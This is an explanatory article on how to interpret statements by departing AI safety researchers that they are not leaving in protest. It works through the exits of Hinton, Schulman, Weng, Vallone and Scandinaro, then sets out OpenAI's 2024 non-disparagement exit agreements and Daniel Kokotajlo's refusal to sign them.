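# How to read AI safety researchers' statements that they are not leaving in protest

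## What a departure statement can claim

Frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google (with its research division Google DeepMind), build the most capable general-purpose AI systems. Their safety researchers work on getting AI models to do what people intend (the field of alignment), test new models for dangerous abilities such as hacking, and advise on whether a model is fit to release. When one of these researchers leaves, the researcher or the company often publicly explains why. That explanation is a departure statement, whether it is a social media post, an essay, a comment to a journalist or a staff memo that later becomes public. Sometimes the researcher or the company adds that the departure has nothing to do with a safety dispute, meaning a disagreement with the employer over how it handles the risks of its AI systems, including whether it devotes enough resources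 and authority to those risks and is honest about them.

Outsiders take an interest in these exits because they see so little else of how a company treats safety. CBS News asked the AI labs in its April 2025 story, *"Godfather of AI" Geoffrey Hinton warns AI could take control from humans*, how much of their computing power went to safety research. None gave a number. Employees know more, but many of them cannot talk. Wilkins (2026), in *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth*, described frustration among Google DeepMind's London staff at legally binding limits on their speech, and The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks* covered the same complaint. A resignation is harder to keep private, so outsiders try to work out from it what the person knew about the company.

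Investors reason in a similar way about talent. In June 2026 two of Google's leading AI researchers, Noam Shazeer and John Jumper, left the company, and its shares fell by as much as 7% in a day, Semafor reported. Kahn (2026), in *Defections from Google DeepMind prompt questions about Alphabet’s efforts*, took the run of exits as a reason to doubt that Google's parent company could stay at the front of the field. Neither man was a safety researcher, and observers didn't need to know their reasons to draw conclusions. But people leave jobs for many reasons, and from outside a resignation in protest can look exactly like a move to be nearer family. The departure statement is usually the first evidence outsiders could use to tell the two apart.

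### Five kinds of statement

Departure statements differ a good deal in how much they commit the speaker to. The examples here are invented.

| Kind | Example | What it tells a reader about a safety dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Express denial | "I'm joining a university lab, and the argument over testing is not why." | The speaker rejects a named dispute as the reason |
| Benign reason only | "After four years I'm moving to Lisbon to be near my parents." | Nothing directly |
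| No reason given | "Friday was my last day. Thank you to a wonderful team." | Nothing |
| Mixed account | "I want to run my own group, and I was tired of fighting for computing time." | A dispute existed, of uncertain weight |
| Open criticism | "I'm leaving because we released a model our own testers wanted to hold back." | A dispute existed, and the speaker faults the employer |

Readers most often confuse an express denial with a benign reason, meaning one that criticises nobody. A researcher who says she is leaving to move to Lisbon for her parents has made no claim about safety. She may be telling the truth about her parents and still have had a bitter dispute with her managers. If a journalist writes that she "did not leave over safety", that denial comes from the journalist. An express denial is riskier for the speaker than a benign reason, because later evidence can contradict it.

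Even an explicit denial covers only what it says. A researcher who denies leaving over a cut to the team's computing budget may still have left over a rushed release. John Schulman's denial when he left OpenAI for Anthropic in 2024 was explicit but fairly narrow, while Jan Leike, who had left OpenAI a few months earlier, openly criticised the company's priorities.

It also matters who is speaking. Suppose a company announces that a researcher "is leaving to return to academic life", and the researcher posts nothing. Readers then have a benign reason from the company and none from her. The company may be faithfully repeating what she told her manager. She may also have given her manager a polite version, or the company may have picked the harmless half of a longer conversation. The announcement could be true in any of these cases, but it is secondhand evidence about her motives from a party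 with a reputation to protect.

Sometimes a company's comment on a departure does not address why the person left. When reporters asked about the exits of June 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, told Semafor that "we have by far the biggest and broadest research bench". His answer responds to investors' worries about Google's strength, but it does not explain why Shazeer and Jumper left.

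### Disagreement, contribution and decisiveness

Press coverage of a departure tends to merge three questions. Did the person disagree with the employer on safety? Did the disagreement contribute to their leaving, making it more likely without being enough on its own? Was it decisive, meaning the person would have stayed without it?

Suppose a safety researcher, Ines, argues in March that her company should delay a model's release for another month of testing, and loses. In June, a university in the city where her partner lives offers her a laboratory. She accepts and posts, "I am not leaving over safety." If she would have taken the laboratory even after winning the argument, the dispute did not decide her departure, and her post is true in the sense she intends. But she still thinks the company released the model too early, so a reader would be wrong to conclude that she had no quarrel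 with it over safety.

Her post leaves open whether the dispute contributed to her departure. Losing in March may be why she answered the university's first email instead of leaving it unanswered, or it may have played no part.

Small changes to the story alter what Ines can honestly write. Suppose she would have turned the university down if she had won the dispute in March, and would have stayed, unhappily, if the university had never called. Then the offer and the dispute are both decisive. "I'm leaving to start a laboratory" is true, but it leaves out the dispute.

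Or suppose each was enough by itself. She would have left for the offer even without the dispute, and she would have resigned over the dispute by autumn even without the offer. Neither is decisive by the definition above, because she would have left without it. Philosophers call this overdetermination. Someone who was ready to resign in protest can therefore honestly say "I would have left anyway," and a reader who asks only whether the dispute was decisive will overlook that readiness.

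All of this assumes that Ines knows what she would have done. People are often unsure why they left a job, and their account can change over the years even if they don't mean to mislead anyone.

### Worry about AI and complaints about an employer

Some departing researchers speak with great alarm about AI but have no complaint against the company they are leaving. Others think the dangers are manageable but that their employer is careless with them. A rough way to tell which kind of worry someone has is to imagine the same person working for a competitor. If the worry would be just as strong there, it is about the technology or the industry, and if it would go away, it is about the employer. Some complaints fall in between. For example, a complaint that all AI companies race each other or lobby against regulation applies to the speaker's own employer without singling it out.

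The best-known exit of this kind is Geoffrey Hinton's. Hinton did much of the early work on neural networks, the technique behind today's AI systems, and joined Google in 2013, when it bought his small company for $44 million (Fortune, 2023). By his own account, he worked there on ways to pass a large model's knowledge to a smaller one, and later on hardware that would use less energy. He was not on a safety team. He left in May 2023, aged 75.

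The *New York Times* broke the news of Hinton's departure on Monday 1 May, and he objected the same day to what he took as its suggestion that he had left to criticise Google. In a tweet carried by DW and the Boston television station WHDH, he wrote that he had left to "talk about the dangers of AI without considering how this impacts Google", and that Google "has acted very responsibly". He was denying that motive while expressing a worry about AI in general. He described the conflict of interest more directly to MIT Technology Review: "As long as I’m paid by Google, I can’t do that." The Christian Science Monitor repeated that remark and reported his view that any praise of Google would be "much more credible" once he no longer worked there. Two days after the *Times* article, he spoke at an MIT Technology Review conference, and MIT Sloan described him there as "sounding the alarm".

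He qualified his praise in remarks that Fortune (2023) published that week. He said Google was behaving as responsibly as one could expect within a capitalist system, but that the law obliged it to serve its shareholders, which he called "a very different thing" from serving everyone. By the competitor test, this is a complaint about the industry, because he could have made it about any listed company.

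Much of the coverage was less precise. PBS News Hour's *'Godfather of AI' on dangers technology poses to society* introduced Geoffrey Hinton as quitting Google over his worries about where AI could lead, and another article by Fortune (2023) said he resigned "specifically to share his concerns". Neither outlet accused Google of anything, but a hurried reader could easily conclude that he quit because of something Google had done.

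Two years later Hinton rejected much of the story. On the podcast *The Diary of a CEO* in June 2025, which Singju Post (2025) transcribed, he said he had left mainly because he was 75, wanted to retire and was making more mistakes when he programmed. His wish to speak freely at the conference had affected only when he left. "I didn’t leave because I was cross with anything Google was doing," he said. A month later, in One Decision's *The AI Threat No One Knows How to Stop* (2025), he said the media's favourite version, in which an honest scientist has to leave Google to tell the truth, was "a myth". His boss had invited him to stay, do safety research and say what he liked. He declined because he thought anyone who takes a company's money ends up censoring himself.

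Hinton's accounts from 2023 and 2025 differ slightly. In the tweet he said he left in order to speak freely, but in the podcasts he gave this as the reason for the timing. His "can't" in 2023 also turns out to have reflected his own scruple rather than an order from Google. Still, he has consistently denied leaving over a grievance against Google, which is the point that matters most here. Google's bland comment in May 2023, that Hinton had retired, fits his later account better than most of the headlines did, which shows that a company's harmless wording is sometimes correct.

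Hinton has criticized Google since leaving. In February 2025 the company removed from its AI principles a pledge not to build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that breaches international norms (Fortune, 2025). CBS News, which interviewed him that April, described him as particularly disappointed with Google over this reversal but did not quote him on it. In the same interview he accused big AI companies in general of lobbying for less regulation, a charge that Nolan (2025) repeated in *‘Godfather of AI’ says AI is like a cute tiger cub*. Google changed its principles 21 months after he left, so the change cannot have been a reason for his exit, and his disappointment over it does not show that he had a hidden quarrel with the company in 2023.

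Hinton's view of military AI has also changed. In June 2026, with the war in Ukraine in mind, he said, "I think it’s more complicated than I used to think," according to Çıtak (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton rethinks AI’s role in warfare after Ukraine conflict*. That November, he was as alarmed as ever about AI as a whole. He told Kennedy (2026), in *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*, that he saw a "significant chance" of AI wiping out humanity and that people were putting far too little effort into preventing it. He doubted Anthropic's argument for pressing ahead in case China gets there first. Kennedy's account of the conversation includes no accusation by Hinton against Google.

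On this evidence, Hinton's denial is probably true. He publicly criticised Google in the spring of 2025 and within weeks said again that he had not left in anger, which suggests he wasn't covering for his former employer. Nothing he said in 2023 points to a dispute with Google over its conduct. Worry about AI did contribute, at least to the timing of his departure, and his age was decisive if his later account is right. He was also in an unusually comfortable position, since he was famous, ready to retire, and had an offer to stay and speak his mind. A mid-career researcher with a contract to honour and shares in the company may be far less free to say what happened.

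When a safety researcher says they are not leaving in protest, a reader can first check whether the new work or opportunity they cite accounts for the move, then whether they were free to criticise the company, and then whether their job had changed before they left. The reader can then compare the statement with those of people who left in open criticism, and find out how often benign reasons for leaving turn out to be incomplete in other fields. Finally, the reader can look at what has come out since and weigh all the evidence together.

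## Leaving for deeper alignment work or a new opportunity

Researchers who move from one AI company to another usually say something about what they want to do next, and outsiders can compare that with what they go on to do. Before making the comparison, a reader needs to identify exactly what the researcher has denied. If a researcher says they are leaving to spend more time on alignment but is running an advertising team a month later, the stated reason becomes doubtful.

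John Schulman's exit from OpenAI is a useful example because he gave several reasons, added an explicit denial, and has since changed jobs again. Schulman co-founded OpenAI and played a large part in creating ChatGPT, and according to NBC DFW he had worked nowhere else since finishing his doctorate at Berkeley in 2016. In early August 2024, he wrote to his colleagues that he was leaving for Anthropic and posted the note on X.

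### What Schulman's note denied

Goldman (2025) quoted the main part of Schulman's note in *OpenAI cofounder John Schulman is joining Mira Murati's startup after brief stint*. Schulman began with two reasons. The first, to "deepen my focus on AI alignment", suggests that he spent less time on alignment at OpenAI than he would have liked, though he did not say why. The second was to "return to hands-on technical work". If that is a complaint at all, it is about management duties, which people complain about in every kind of research organisation.

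He said he chose Anthropic because he expected to gain new perspectives there and to work "alongside people deeply engaged with the topics I’m most interested in". This was the closest he came to comparing OpenAI unfavorably with Anthropic. OpenAI had lost several alignment researchers that spring, so a reader could take him to mean that the people he most wanted to work with were now elsewhere, but he could have written the same thing about any good laboratory.

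Schulman then wrote, "I'm not leaving due to lack of support for alignment research at OpenAI," and added that company leaders had been "very committed to investing in this area." The denial alone would have left open the possibility that he thought the support was poor but was leaving for other reasons. The praise rules that out, unless he was insincere. It also put him publicly at odds with Jan Leike, who had accused OpenAI in May of putting products ahead of safety, and whom Schulman was about to join at Anthropic.

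He finished by calling the decision "a personal one", based on how he wanted to focus his efforts. That phrase excludes very little, since resigning on principle is also a personal decision, but readers often take it as a denial of protest.

Schulman denied that he was leaving because of a lack of support for alignment research at OpenAI. "Support" can reasonably include money, staff, computing power and managers' backing. He did not mention whether OpenAI released models too early, whether he trusted its leaders, or whether its board could hold them to account.

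People were arguing in particular about OpenAI's leaders and board. NBC DFW recounted that the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023 and that he returned after employees protested. Helen Toner, who gave up her board seat in the upheaval, later said that Altman had given the board incorrect information about the company's safety processes. The law firm WilmerHale, which reviewed the affair, found that the board had not been concerned about product safety when it dismissed him.

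Schulman's silence on these subjects is not evidence that he had complaints about them. He was responding to Leike's charge, which was in the news, and people rarely use a farewell note to list complaints they don't have. But his silence does limit what a reader can conclude. Harrison Dupré's *OpenAI Cofounder Quits to Join Rival Started by Other Defectors* went too far in saying that, from Schulman's perspective, OpenAI's safety efforts were "tip-top". Schulman had praised the company's investment in alignment research, but the note as quoted gives no opinion on how OpenAI tested or released its products.

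### Three months in charge of alignment

Schulman's role at OpenAI had changed shortly before he left. In May 2024, when the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel interviewed him, Schulman was leading post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model into a usable assistant. That month Leike and Ilya Sutskever, who led OpenAI's Superalignment team, left the company. OpenAI then disbanded the team, which had worked on controlling AI systems more capable than people.

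Accounts of the role Schulman took on differ slightly. The Decoder's *John Schulman, OpenAI co-founder and key ChatGPT developer, leaves for Anthropic* described him as set to take over Leike's position, while Harrison Dupré wrote that OpenAI had already promoted him to its lead safety role. NBC DFW identified him as head of alignment science and reported that OpenAI announced in June that he would join a safety and security committee that advised the board.

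OpenAI had put him in charge of alignment, and within about three months he left to focus on alignment. This seems odd, and it is the strongest reason for suspicion in this case. A wish to work on alignment can't explain his exit without his second reason, since he already had one of the most senior alignment jobs in the company. A head of alignment science presumably spends a good part of the week sitting on committees, advising directors and, in this case, dealing with the aftermath of a team's collapse. Anthropic could offer him the research without these other duties. He might have asked OpenAI for the same arrangement, but he doesn't say in his note whether he did.

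He may also have felt short of time. The Decoder reported that on a podcast about two months before he left, he said artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do most of what people can) might arrive within two to three years. Someone who believed that would have good reason to spend their time on experiments rather than in committee meetings.

The people at Anthropic gave Schulman another reason to go there. Leike, who had taken his expertise to Anthropic after falling out with OpenAI, replied to the announcement, "Very excited to be working together again!" A safety dispute could therefore have contributed to Schulman's exit even though the dispute wasn't his own. In that case, every word of his denial would be true, and OpenAI would still have lost him partly because of how it had handled Leike's complaint.

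OpenAI did not try to explain Schulman's move. ARY News' *OpenAI co-founder quits, joins rival company* reported that a spokesperson thanked him for his "dedicated efforts in advancing alignment research". Altman called him a "brilliant researcher" and a "great friend", and Schulman told his colleagues in closing that he would be "rooting for you all".

Warm words on both sides make a bitter dispute less likely, but people who have worked together for almost nine years might also write them after a real disagreement. OpenAI also had reasons to welcome what Schulman wrote about investment. The week before, according to NBC DFW, Altman had said the company was still committed to keeping 20% of its computing resources for safety.

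### Leaving Anthropic after five months

Reuters' *John Schulman leaves AI startup Anthropic* (2025) reported Schulman's departure in early February, about six months after he announced his exit from OpenAI and, by Goldman's count, five months after he joined Anthropic. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Reuters that the company supported Schulman's decision "to pursue new opportunities".

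Schulman confirmed the news in a post preserved in the forum thread *John Schulman leaves OpenAI for Anthropic*. He wrote that he had enjoyed the research and the people but had chosen another opportunity that he found "extremely compelling". He thanked "Jared, Jan, Dario and others", presumably Kaplan, Leike and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and promised more details in the coming weeks.

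The opportunity was a start-up led by Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, and later named Thinking Machines Lab. When Goldman reported the move, the company had not yet announced a name or a clear product direction, and Goldman wrote that it was unclear why Schulman had left Anthropic so soon.

Schulman's move to Murati's company after five months weakens the "deeper alignment" reason, though less than it may seem to. Five months is a short time to deepen his alignment work, and Murati had announced nothing to suggest that her company would focus mainly on alignment. If Schulman had wanted to do alignment research above everything else, he would probably have stayed where Leike was doing it.

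But in August 2024 Schulman was explaining his move to Anthropic, and the order of events counts against the idea that he was hiding a plan. Murati didn't leave OpenAI until September and, according to media reports that Goldman cited, was in talks to raise money in October. Unless she and Schulman were already planning a company while they both worked at OpenAI, the opportunity that drew him away from Anthropic did not exist when he chose to go there. His other August reasons are also fairly consistent with the second move, since a young start-up can offer plenty of hands-on work.

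Schulman's second move also weakens the suspicion of a hidden protest. If he had left OpenAI because it neglected safety research, and had concealed this out of politeness, one would expect him to stay at Anthropic for a while. Its founders were former OpenAI staff who, as Harrison Dupré noted, had felt that OpenAI did not focus enough on safety. Instead, he left for a company that had no record on safety, good or bad, which looks more like a researcher following interesting projects and people he likes.

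Schulman's quick exit from Anthropic is much weaker evidence about the subjects his denial left open. If he had lost trust in OpenAI's leaders, for instance, he would have wanted to leave OpenAI, but we could infer very little from that about how long he would stay anywhere else.

Schulman may not have had much financial reason to stay for his Anthropic shares either. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in 2026, told Axios that employees had to stay six months before their stock vested, or became theirs (*Scoop*, 2026). If the same rule applied in early 2025, Schulman probably left just before his stock would have vested, though someone of his standing could well have negotiated other terms.

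He still talks about AI in public, and in September 2026 he was a guest on a podcast episode, Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*. The press does not seem to have reported a fuller explanation from him of either move, in an interview or in court. Outsiders still know his reasons mainly from two short posts, each written around the time he changed jobs.

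### What draws researchers from one lab to another

A researcher's move is weaker evidence of dissatisfaction with the old employer when the new one would be attractive even to someone with no complaints. By 2026, the leading AI companies were very attractive employers.

Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) describes what draws researchers to new jobs. Some get pay offers that are hard to refuse, or want shares in OpenAI or Anthropic before those companies go public. Some fear that their skills will lose value once AI systems do more of the research, so they want to earn while they can. Researchers also care about computing power, influence over what a company builds, and the freedom to follow their own technical approach. A recruiter told Axios that "some ego about changing the world" was also a factor.

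These attractions can draw researchers away without any dispute, and they draw people to Anthropic as well as to its rivals. A source told Axios that Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had expressed concern about new people coming for the money rather than the mission. If he has that concern, outsiders shouldn't assume that everyone who joins Anthropic does so for the mission.

Like Schulman, Andrej Karpathy was a founding member of OpenAI who later joined Anthropic, but his new job does not itself suggest a safety motive. Axios' *OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy joins Anthropic* (2026) reported in May that he was joining the pre-training team, which runs the large first stage of training that gives a model its core knowledge and abilities. That work is mainly aimed at making models more capable.

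Changing employers is also easy. Axios' *AI startup founders are in flux* (2026) argued that AI labs build such similar products that the line between competing and collaborating can blur, and that many founders of AI companies are researchers at heart who are not strongly attached to running a business. Founders can also sell some of their shares early, so they have less to lose by leaving. When moving is this easy, a modest attraction is enough to prompt it, and an outsider has less need to look for a grievance to explain the departure.

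Murati's company shows how quickly a start-up's appeal can fade. *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati's $12 billion startup* (Kahn and Goldman, 2026) reports that the company was worth $12 billion by January 2026. Schulman had joined less than a year earlier, when it did not yet have a name, and anyone who arrived near the beginning could hope for a valuable stake. Yet the article also reports that several key employees were leaving to return to OpenAI.

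*The AI lab revolving door spins ever faster*, an article from the same week, described the exit of three of the start-up's executives as abrupt and "seemingly acrimonious". Such a quarrel can easily be about strategy, credit or personal differences rather than the risks of AI, and people keep those quarrels quiet too. So even good evidence that a researcher left unhappy doesn't show that the researcher left over safety.

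Some attractions of a new job, however, are hard to separate from disputes at the old one. A researcher who says "they offered me more computing power" has given a benign reason, but if her old employer had refused her requests for computing power to test its models, she would be describing only half of a safety dispute over resources. Similarly, a person may want more authority at the next company after losing several arguments at the last one. Schulman's note is unusually helpful because he praised OpenAI's investment in alignment, which ruled out the most obvious grievance that "deepen my focus" might have concealed. Most people who leave for an opportunity don't say publicly whether they first asked for it where they were.

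### Weng, Vallone and Scandinaro

Three other safety researchers made well-publicised moves between November 2024 and February 2026. In the statements the press quoted, each gave a benign reason or talked only about the new job, and none explicitly denied a dispute.

| Researcher | Move | Old work | New work | Attractions that need no dispute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lilian Weng | Left OpenAI in November 2024, later joined Thinking Machines Lab | Vice-president of research and safety | Co-founder of a start-up | Founding a company, former colleagues |
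| Andrea Vallone | OpenAI to Anthropic, announced January 2026 | Head of model policy research | Alignment research on Claude's behaviour | Colleagues, continuing the same research |
| Dylan Scandinaro | Anthropic to OpenAI, announced February 2026 | Member of a safety team | Head of preparedness | Authority, high pay |

Weng, who had been a vice-president only since August, gave the vaguest reason for leaving. In a post quoted in AI News' *OpenAI Loses Key Safety Researcher Lilian Weng Amid Leadership Changes*, she wrote that after seven years at OpenAI she felt "ready to reset and explore something new". She expressed "extremely high confidence" in the Safety Systems team she was leaving, which had more than 80 members according to News Minimalist's *OpenAI safety researcher Lilian Weng announces departure after seven years*. She was praising her own staff, so readers can infer little about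 her view of her superiors.

She did not name her next job when she left, so nobody could compare it with her reason then. That became possible when she emerged as a co-founder of Thinking Machines Lab, but the comparison was not very informative because almost any job would have counted as "something new".

Weng's next departure, from Thinking Machines Lab in July 2026, is more instructive. She wrote that the company's "consistent stress and workload" had pushed her beyond what her health could sustain, and she was back at OpenAI within about two days. Constantin (2026) put the two events side by side in *Lilian Weng leaves Thinking Machines, rejoins OpenAI in days*. They seem at first to contradict each other, because one of the world's most competitive companies is an unlikely place to recover from overwork.

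According to Axios, Weng had said that being a co-founder was taking a toll on her health and that she wanted a more focused position, not that she was leaving AI. Huxiu's *翁荔被爆重返OpenAI，24小时前，刚因身体原因从Thinking Machines Lab离职* (2026), a Chinese account of the move, likewise reported that she was giving up the boundless responsibility of a co-founder but still wanted a research job. Her new job fits that explanation reasonably well, although leading a senior team at OpenAI may also be demanding. A reader who had seen only the headline "left for her health" would have thought she was contradicting herself, mostly because the headline left out the rest of her explanation.

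Her return to OpenAI is also evidence about why she left. Her new team supports work that includes recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI. If she had quit in 2024 because she thought OpenAI was reckless, it would be surprising for her to return less than two years later to help with that. Her return is not proof, since people change their minds and some go back to a company they distrust in the hope of improving it, but it is better evidence than anything in her 2024 post. According to Huxiu's summary, she left OpenAI without any conflict of ideas, but the article itself supports only the smaller claim that she did not criticise the company in public.

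Of the three cases, Vallone's seems to fit best. Over three years at OpenAI, she built up its model policy research team, and in her last year she led research on how models should respond to users who show signs of emotional dependence or mental distress. In January 2026 she joined Anthropic's alignment team under Leike. Field, in *An OpenAI safety research lead departed for Anthropic*, quoted her as "eager to continue my research at Anthropic" by shaping how Claude behaves in novel contexts.

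Yet Vallone's motive is less clear because her two jobs were so similar. When a researcher moves to do something new, the new work helps to explain the move. Her reasons must instead lie largely in differences between the employers, such as colleagues, pay, authority or how each company treated the work.

Vallone's subject was painful for the industry because some users had killed themselves after confiding in chatbots, and several families were suing. To an outsider, it is as easy to imagine a dispute at OpenAI over how to respond as it is to imagine that the attention made every lab want to hire her. Sam Bowman, a leader of her new team, wrote that he was proud of how seriously Anthropic took the problem of how an AI system should behave. The words are his rather than Vallone's, and he was promoting his own employer, though readers may hear a dig at OpenAI in them.

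On 3 February 2026, Altman announced that Scandinaro, from an AI safety team at Anthropic, would become OpenAI's head of preparedness. OpenAI's preparedness team assesses whether the company's models could cause catastrophic harm. Alignment researchers had more often moved in the opposite direction, from OpenAI to Anthropic, and only weeks earlier *The AI lab revolving door spins ever faster* had described Anthropic as still pulling them away.

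The Decoder's *OpenAI hires Anthropic's Dylan Scandinaro to lead AI safety* quoted Altman as calling Scandinaro "by far the best candidate". Scandinaro warned of "risks of extreme and even irrecoverable harm" and said there was a lot of work to do and not much time. His warning explains why he would want a job in preparedness, but not why he wanted to leave Anthropic, which also has such risks to manage.

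The job's pay and seniority were clear attractions. OpenAI had advertised base pay of up to $555,000 a year, according to Tang, in *OpenAI fills safety job listed at US$555,000 with Anthropic hire*, and he would head a function in which he had previously appeared, publicly, to be one member of a team. His authority may have been less secure than the title implied. *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process* (Dent, 2026) relays an August report in the *Financial Times* that OpenAI had disbanded the team in July. OpenAI disputes this and says that the team remains, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026). Both accounts concern events after he had accepted the job.

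To be consistent, a reader who counts Vallone's move to Anthropic as a vote against OpenAI's safety record ought to count Scandinaro's move as a vote against Anthropic's. Few people would find the second conclusion convincing, because his promotion explains the move so well. Moves are also hard to interpret as votes because a researcher who is very worried about AI may join either the company she trusts most or the one where she thinks the danger is greatest and her help will matter more.

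### What the next job can settle

Leike, Schulman and Vallone all left OpenAI and went to work on alignment at Anthropic. Leike had criticised OpenAI in public, Schulman had praised it on the point Leike attacked, and Vallone did neither in the statements the press quoted. A reader therefore cannot tell from their destination which of them left in protest. Only a few companies have the most advanced models and the computing power to study them, so researchers with different motives end up in the same places.

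A researcher's next job is most informative when their stated reason for leaving was specific enough to turn out wrong. Schulman said he wanted to deepen his focus on alignment, and his exit from Anthropic after five months is some evidence against that. A vague reason, such as Weng's wish for something new, is not more credible just because nothing has contradicted it, since almost any next job would fit.

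A person's next job can fit their stated reason for leaving even if they also had a dispute with the company. When Murati resigned from OpenAI in September 2024, she said she wanted time for "my own exploration". She then started a company, which fits that reason well enough. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* reports that in 2026, in recorded testimony for the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, she said Altman had been "creating chaos" and had at times been deceptive with her and others. Her testimony doesn't establish that she left for that reason, or that the trouble was about safety. But she plainly had a serious complaint about OpenAI's leadership, which nobody could have learned from her next job.

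Schulman's denial, read as narrowly as he wrote it, is probably true. He praised OpenAI's support for alignment research when he could have said nothing about it, his other reasons for leaving make sense for a newly promoted researcher, and he soon left his next employer, the company a safety protester would most likely have chosen. His job changes are weak evidence about whether he also had doubts about OpenAI's leaders or releases. He may also have had reason to omit such doubts from his note. After almost nine years at OpenAI, he presumably had a large stake in the company, and he was writing less than three months after a public scandal over the contracts it used to keep departing employees quiet.

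## Whether the leaver was free to criticise

If Schulman had left OpenAI in April 2024 instead of August, the company would probably have asked him to promise never to criticise it or mention the promise. Outsiders reading his friendly farewell would not have known that he could have lost his shares for writing a critical one. So a second check on a departure statement is to find out what the speaker stood to lose by criticising the company. This check can start with contracts, because contractual penalties are the easiest of these losses to document.

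A non-disparagement clause bars a former employee from criticising the company, while a confidentiality agreement, often called an NDA, bars them from revealing particular information. If Ines, the hypothetical researcher who lost an argument over testing, signed only a confidentiality agreement, she can call her old company's managers reckless as long as she doesn't reveal what she learned in private. A non-disparagement clause would forbid her to say so even if she relied only on public information.

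### How OpenAI's exit papers worked

On 17 May 2024, days after Leike and Sutskever resigned, Piper (2024) described OpenAI's exit agreement in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't*. Her second Vox article, the following week, drew on hundreds of pages of leaked documents and reproduced the most important ones.

OpenAI employees often received most of their expected pay as equity units that vested over time. Most people assumed that the company could not take back vested units, just as it could not reclaim salary it had already paid. OpenAI was then worth about $80 billion, so a leaver's vested units could be worth millions of dollars.

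When someone left, OpenAI sent a separation letter giving them 60 days to sign a release of claims (a promise not to sue) or lose their vested units. Many employers ask for such a release, usually in return for severance pay. But OpenAI's release also contained a non-disparagement clause, and in return for signing, the leaver received only permission to keep units they had already earned.

The clause had no end date, and the agreement forbade the leaver from acknowledging that it existed. Anyone who signed and later broke the agreement could also lose their vested equity, even years after signing.

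In practice, leavers often had much less than 60 days. In two cases that Vox reviewed, the papers expired after seven days. One employee asked for another week to study them, and an OpenAI representative replied that the agreement "requires your signature within 7 days". Another employee, who wanted two more weeks, was warned by email that refusing to sign "could impact your equity". An employment lawyer in California told Vox that threatening to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual".

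Most people signed. When one man refused and consulted a lawyer, OpenAI dropped the threat to cancel his units but told him he would not be eligible for future "tender events", in which a private company lets current and former employees sell their shares. OpenAI was not listed on a stock market, so there was no other easy way to sell, and he could have kept his units indefinitely without ever turning them into money. The incorporation documents of the company that held the equity gave OpenAI complete discretion over who could take part in these sales and allowed it to reduce to zero the holdings of anyone it dismissed.

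Because these papers were secret, outsiders could mistake former employees' silence for contentment. According to *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a post on a forum popular with AI safety researchers, OpenAI had stopped hundreds of former employees from criticising it while keeping most other people, including many of its own staff, from realising this. A former employee's silence before May 2024 is therefore almost no evidence of whether they were content with the company.

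### Kokotajlo's refusal to sign

Daniel Kokotajlo joined OpenAI as a governance researcher in 2022 and resigned in 2024. He wrote publicly that he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly around the time it built artificial general intelligence. He refused to sign the exit agreement, which put about $2 million of equity at risk, according to TIME.

A forum user, simeon_c, suggested online that charitable funders might reward Kokotajlo for refusing. In the discussion that followed, Kokotajlo said the equity was probably worth at least 85% of his family's net worth. When another user asked what this meant, he confirmed that the family had $15 left for every $85 he had given up.

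"Basically I wanted to retain my ability to criticize the company in the future," he explained, adding that he wasn't yet sure what he would want to say and was a bit scared of media attention. He didn't present himself as impatient to reveal a scandal.

Kokotajlo's refusal is a costly signal, an act that is believable because someone whose claim was false would lose too much by doing it. Someone content with OpenAI would be very unlikely to risk most of his family's wealth for the right to criticise it, so Kokotajlo had very likely lost confidence in the company. His refusal is much weaker evidence that he was right to, since people can make large sacrifices for mistaken beliefs.

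Kokotajlo's refusal did not leave him entirely free to criticise OpenAI, because he still owed it confidentiality under a contract he had signed on joining. When he and others went public with their worries in June 2024, his only specific charge in the press that day was that "some employees believed" Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in its search engine without proper testing, which Microsoft denied. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* offered the agreements with OpenAI as one possible explanation for why the charges seemed so thin. Another is that Kokotajlo objected mainly to the company's general direction, which is hard to express as a list of incidents.

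### OpenAI's reversal

OpenAI first told Piper that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people refused to sign. Sources close to the company told her that they understood this to be a change of policy. The next day Altman acknowledged that the exit papers had contained a provision about cancelling equity. He apologised and wrote that he "did not know this was happening".

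The documents made it harder to accept that Altman had not known of the threat. He had signed the incorporation documents of April 2023, and Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, had signed a separation letter that contained the threat. Kwon told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that his team had noticed it about a month earlier. Altman may have signed the documents without reading them closely. Whether he knew makes little difference to how to read old departure statements, because the leavers faced the same threat either way.

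By 22 May, OpenAI had gone further and said it would remove non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers. It also said it would release former employees from the clauses they had signed, except where the clause was mutual, meaning that the company had also promised not to criticise the employee. That exception probably covered only a handful of people. OpenAI also wrote to former employees to say that it would not cancel their units, whether or not they had signed. If it kept that promise, Kokotajlo did not lose his equity, though he could not have known this when he refused to sign.

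Silence was still hard to interpret just after the reversal, because few people had confirmed in public that OpenAI had released them, and those who had not heard from the company were presumably still forbidden to mention the clause. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* proposed that former employees who were free to speak should say so. Cullen O'Keefe, a policy researcher who had recently left, had already stated that he had no non-disparagement obligation to OpenAI. A declaration like his takes little effort and makes later silence much easier to interpret.

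When Vox asked OpenAI whether it would use share sales to punish people, a spokesperson replied that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price wherever they worked, and that the company didn't expect this to change. Piper noted that OpenAI had yet to promise to let critics sell.

### Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

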